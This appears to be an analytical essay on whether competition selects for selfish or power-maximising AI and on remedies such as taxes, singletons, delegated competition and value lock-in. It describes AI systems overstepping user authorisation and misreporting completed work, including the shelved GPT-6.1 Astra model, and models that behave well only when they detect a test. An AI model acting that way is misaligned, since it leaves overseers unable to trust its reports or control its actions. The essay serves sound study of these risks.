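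Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of humans, whatever the AI intends. An AI that takes over somebody's job often counts. So does one that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper. By this definition, a translation program that put translators out of work could be selfish even if it only translated. The conclusion that selfish AIs will spread is therefore easier to accept than it sounds, but it is also much weaker than the claim that power-maximisers will spread.

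Hendrycks adds a step he calls *fitness convergence*, in which AIs that can edit their own values start to value fitness directly and outcompete those that don't. Like other agents that rewrite themselves to compete, an AI that also had other goals would have no reason to remove the last of those goals. But a developer could remove them. A company might train its agent to care only about market share, regardless of the agent's own view of the change.

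In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that people do the selecting. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection. But evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they think it becomes less so as intelligent planners direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits such as docility and obedience. On this view, even a fiercely competitive market needn't favour selfish machines if customers want obedient ones.

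In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, both digital and biological, and says that instrumental convergence rests on more contested assumptions. Human Progress, summarizing his position, also warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. So his disagreement with Hendrycks is mainly about how much control people will have over what gets selected.

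The comparison with breeding is less reassuring when breeders compete. Every poultry farmer might prefer to breed sturdy, healthy hens, but if shops buy the cheapest eggs, a farmer who breeds for health instead of egg numbers may go out of business. Farmers can therefore end up with hens that none of them wanted, even though they chose which ones to breed.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. As Hendrycks points out, an AI can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Suppose one assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks and reports this accurately, while another completes 85 and claims 95. A customer who believes both will choose the second. If the customer checks some tasks at random and believes the claims about the rest, the second assistant will look better until the customer checks more than half. A customer who drops any assistant caught lying needs far fewer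 checks, since checking 20 tasks would expose the second assistant about nine times out of ten.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard, but it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

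This is the kind of selection that Boudry and Friederich describe. A planner with foresight rejected a model for being disobedient, even though it was more persistent than its predecessor. The two traits may be connected, since a model that learns to keep trying when blocked may also learn to get around restrictions.

Still, the case is a fairly easy test. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI's safety standard and its customers' interests largely coincided. It would be harder to shelve a model that customers loved but was dangerous to everybody else. OpenAI has turned away some business of this kind. When El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job, though it accepted their jobs on sales and social media messages.

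The standard also applies mainly at release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. But a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it, and an experimental OpenAI model had already accessed an Australian health system database.

Tests can also miss models that behave well only during tests. Hendrycks compares these to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only when regulators were measuring them. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models. Twenty stay within their instructions, 75 overstep them openly, and five overstep them only when they detect no signs of a test. A test that catches all 75 open cases leaves 25 models, including the other five. This cuts the share of models that overstep from 80 to 20 per cent, but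 repeating the same test won't remove any of the five.

A developer finds it harder to keep strict safety standards when its rivals have lower ones. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and the stricter one loses 4 per cent of its customers to the other each year because of delays. If no customers move the other way, its share falls to about a third in ten years. If the rival loses 1 per cent of its customers to the stricter developer each year because its models are unsafe, the stricter developer's share eventually settles at a fifth. The stricter developer keeps half the market only if the rival also loses 4 per cent a year.

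The strict developer could also lower its own standard before it lost many customers, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its pledge to pause. How long a strict standard lasts depends partly on who suffers when a model fails. Customers have much more reason to leave if an assistant lies to them about its work than if it serves them well by breaking into a stranger's computer.

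## Whether competition can be limited, and at what cost

A developer with strict safety standards wouldn't lose customers to a laxer rival if the law held both to the same standard. Such a law counters selection by changing which developer prospers, so it can work without changing what either wants. The problem described by the argument from reasoning needs a different remedy, because it arises within a single mind.

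To answer that argument, it is enough to give the mind good ends and make sure that it judges any new ends by those. Suppose engineers do this perfectly with the forest machine, so that forests remain its only goal. Its share of the world's resources still falls if a power-maximiser grows faster. As Carlsmith points out, some goals may be a handicap even if engineers can aim an AI system at them perfectly.

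Limiting competition wouldn't help against an agent with bad goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could still turn everything into paperclips if it had no rivals.

### Changing what competition rewards

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considers what people could do if competition favoured agents without consciousness or hobbies. He sees only two options. People could prevent such agents from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that agents worth caring about do best in at least part of the economy.

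He calls prevention a non-starter. Exact copying isn't enough, because minds change as they learn, and preventing those changes might require a static society that banned enhancement and experiment. Some people also already put fitness first, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. Prevention could still play a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

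The remaining option is to change which agents competition rewards. Laws and customs already help to determine who thrives, so Bostrom doesn't regard this as supporting the weak. A ban on outsourcing mental functions would often rule out the most efficient way to get work done. He thinks it would be better to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies. Other kinds of agent could remain, since many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans today.

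Suppose a government taxes the reinvestors, whose wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, and gives the money to the spenders, whose wealth grows by 2.7 per cent. If the tax takes 0.1 per cent of the reinvestors' wealth each year and the spenders hold a third of all wealth, the transfer adds 0.2 per cent to the spenders' wealth, so both groups' wealth grows by 2.9 per cent. If the spenders' share fell below a third, the same tax would add proportionally more to their wealth, and their share would recover. A tax of 0.15 per cent would keep their share at half.

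The government would also have to tell real spenders from reinvestors who bought the smallest orchestra that counted.

Bostrom doubts that people who value music lovers would support them without a tax, partly because of theft, drifting values and free riders. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that there will always be music lovers, and a fund could do it for $1 from each person. Everyone would gain if everyone paid. But if each dollar raises the chance of success by one in a million, giving it is worth only a hundredth of a cent to the donor, so nobody gives.

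If a government used the tax in only part of the world, its economy would grow by 2.9 per cent a year while a neighbouring country of pure reinvestors grew by 3 per cent. If the two started out equal, selection between countries would reduce the first country's share of their combined wealth to 1 per cent in about 4,600 years, or much sooner among fast-copying uploads. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might abandon its policy before it had lost much.

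He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It could interfere very little with daily life, and could allow experiments because it could still step in if one went wrong.

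"Only" is too strong if every resource has a secure owner. A country could then grow slowly, or not at all, and keep what it had. Bostrom's conclusion is more convincing when there are unclaimed resources to race for or when strong countries can rob weak ones.

### The deadline for coordination

Unclaimed resources in space may also set a deadline for coordination. Hanson calls the period when coordination matters most the "crucial era", and thinks it begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, people there can send richer and better-equipped forces after colonists who break the rules. They lose this advantage as growth and innovation slow.

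Suppose colonists leave without permission, travelling at an average of half the speed of light, and a government sends newer ships after them 100 years later. If the newer ships average 90 per cent of light speed, they catch up after another 125 years. If they are only 1 per cent faster than the colonists' ships, catching up takes 10,000 years, and if they are no faster, they never catch up.

Weapons don't let the center control colonists at the frontier. An observer 1,000 light-years behind the frontier sees it as it was 1,000 years ago, and a beam fired from there takes at least another 1,000 years to arrive, so the colonists can dodge it by moving unpredictably. Hanson expects central threats and rewards to stop working once enough colonists with varied personalities are far enough away and moving fast enough.

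A central power would therefore have to influence the colonists before they left. Hanson allows that one standard personality could control the whole expansion if a strong government made every colonist share it and each colonist worked to prevent any deviation. Bostrom similarly suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of these laws would require colonists to pass the same desire on to their descendants, with stricter checks as technology improved.

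The checks would have to keep improving. If each generation in a single line of descent has a one in 1,000 chance of losing the desire, the line is almost certain to lose it within 10,000 generations. If the risk halves every generation, the total risk stays below one in 500, however long the line continues. But if the number of colonies doubles every generation, the risk for each colony has to fall by more than half each time to keep the total risk low.

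Bostrom says that a singleton could postpone widespread space colonisation until it had developed the technology to limit competition. But it would have to exist before anyone else began colonising, possibly long before people had decided what they wanted it to protect.

### What control could cost

Carlsmith thinks the usual answer to power-maximisers is to prevent them from ever arising or becoming strong enough to be a problem. This could mean forbidding people to create certain minds, or limiting reproduction, space settlement, technological progress or military strength. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

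An authority with such powers might become a tyranny, prove incompetent, or keep out anyone with a better idea, as a guild might. To stay in control, it would have to anticipate conflicts within its own ranks and selection at many levels, without stopping people from learning and changing their minds. Carlsmith warns against comparing unrestrained competition with one's favourite version of control, because an attempt at control may produce something much worse.

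He gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how the decision depends on the chance of success and the value of each outcome. Suppose unrestrained competition would lead to a future worth 20 points, good limits would lead to one worth 80, and a failed attempt at limits would lead to a tyranny worth zero. Trying to impose limits is then worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in four. If the tyranny would instead be worth minus 40, the chance has to be better than one in two. If, with the tyranny still at minus 40, unrestrained competition would lead to a future worth 50, the chance has to be better than three in four.

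New technology could make a tyranny harder to escape. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a hypothetical Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator who designed citizens never to want to rebel might not need to watch them.

Some of these powers may be necessary anyway. People might want to stop anyone from creating minds that enjoy causing suffering, or from building a weapon that could destroy everything. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures require a good deal of constraint, at least on power-maximisers, despite the risks.

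### Hanson's case for letting values change

Hanson accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values. In a reply to Alexander's essay on Moloch, he argues that competition has shaped life on Earth for four billion years, and that the creatures with brains it produced seem, on average, to have had lives worth living. He fears that a single global system could decay or destroy itself, and thinks competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust protection against this. He recommends testing solutions to shared problems on a small scale and spreading those that work, rather than relying on central control.

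He also asks which values people want to preserve. He imagines his descendants communicating mostly by text and gradually losing interest in sound, so that music becomes a minority taste while other arts flourish. He doesn't think this would be so terrible that people should risk everything to prevent it.

That seems reasonable for music, but Hanson himself predicts a much bigger change. He expects further competition to lead his descendants to value reproduction directly and in the abstract, which would make them close to power-maximisers. So he largely accepts the prediction of the argument from selection, and disagrees with Alexander mainly about how bad the outcome would be. Someone could be comfortable with new art forms and still want to prevent a future in which nobody made art for its own sake.

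The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend centuries working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He accepted that this would require locking in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) objects that powers strong enough to limit competition could bring about the uniformity that MacAskill fears. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such powers than under competition.

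### Competing through deputies

Christiano proposes letting competition continue but *decoupling* it from *deliberation*, in which people learn, argue and work out what they want. *Competition* includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. The aim is to keep the needs of competition from determining what people end up wanting.

Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could pause their contest while they think, but an effective pause would have to cover any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Instead, each could have a trustworthy AI system earn money, fight if necessary and keep its owner safe. Alice and Bob could then take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted before telling their systems. This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, because Alice's system has to compete as well as one that nobody controls.

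Persuasion is hard to fit into the scheme. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but talking also lets them manipulate each other, which gives both a reason to become smarter faster. They could deliberate apart, but might become enemies in the meantime. Christiano doesn't expect a clean solution.

The state of the contest also affects what they can agree on. While neither knows who will win, both might promise to treat the loser with respect if they win. Once Alice has won, she has less reason to make that promise. They could try to agree early, or arrange not to learn the result until they have agreed.

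Christiano sees another drawback to decoupling, because competition now acts as a check on bad thinking. If Alice never considers what to do with her resources, or Bob's community reasons its way to something insane, they would normally lose out to others, but under perfect decoupling they would keep everything. Christiano is comfortable with decoupling on balance, but suggests keeping some safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

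### Dividing things up in advance

Secure property could also reduce the pressure to compete, since agents could safely use their resources for their own ends. Enforcing property rights might require a singleton, but Forethought describes an alternative in which defence is so much easier than attack that a balance of power lasts indefinitely. Countries could then keep different values without a world government to protect them. But easy defence doesn't prevent a race for resources that nobody owns yet.

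The contestants could divide those resources before setting out. If the forest machine and a paperclip machine each had a secure right to half of the reachable galaxies, neither would gain much from travelling faster. The agreement would also have to bind their successors and prevent anyone else from launching, since a third party could otherwise take galaxies from both.

AI systems might enforce such agreements. Forethought suggests that two countries could build a treaty into the goals of all their military and law-enforcement AI systems, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. Neither would then have to rely on the other's continuing goodwill. If the treaty covered every major power and the systems could enforce it against newcomers, the arrangement would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even without a world government. It would need less central power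 than a government that could rewrite the rules, but it might be just as hard to undo.

An expiry date would reduce that danger. Forethought's *Better Futures* proposes explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. These would work better for a pause for deliberation than for permanently banning power-maximisers, because power-maximisers could wait for the commitments to expire.

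### Could values last for millions of years?

The more permanent remedies all work only if someone can keep a law or a goal stable for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes a more detailed case. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

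Storing the values is the easiest part. An institution can keep many copies in different places and follow the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about three in 10,000 with three copies, and about one in two billion with eleven. The copies could be whole minds, which could judge situations that no written law covers.

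Storing a mind perfectly doesn't stop it from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly restarting original copies and asking them to judge what the more experienced minds are doing. The institution could guard against a biased briefing by giving several copies the same facts in different orders and checking whether they agree. If an argument kept changing minds in ways the institution feared, the institution could forbid anyone to study it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

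Resetting and testing minds might be a moral catastrophe if they were conscious. The paper acknowledges that doing so raises serious ethical problems, but points out that an unscrupulous institution might do it anyway.

The institution would also have to survive its enemies. With overwhelming military and economic power, it could assign a loyal AI system to watch every person, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt that would be necessary. Copies in many places would protect it from natural disasters. Leaving aside alien civilisations, the researchers think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because a society that accepted stagnation could last that long. These claims don't address whether anyone will build such a society.

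In his review of MacAskill, Hanson objects that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values, and that software decays even though it doesn't age. He also expects any power that dominated Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. His examples show that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. They are less persuasive against the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, which could bring back founders to check what their successors are doing, as no nation can. Founders who returned after a million years might still struggle to understand the world they were judging, though an institution could make their task easier by letting the world change less.

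Ageing may have done less to end dictatorships than one would think. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators apparently lose power in other ways, and an institution would have to guard against those ways too.

A stable institution needn't fix every value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to protect an institution against all change except from sources people endorse, such as moral reflection or democratic votes. But voting would bring selection back if uploads could copy themselves and each copy had a vote. A single upload whose copies doubled every day would outnumber a billion other voters in 30 days. The constitution would have to restrict copying or deny some copies a vote.
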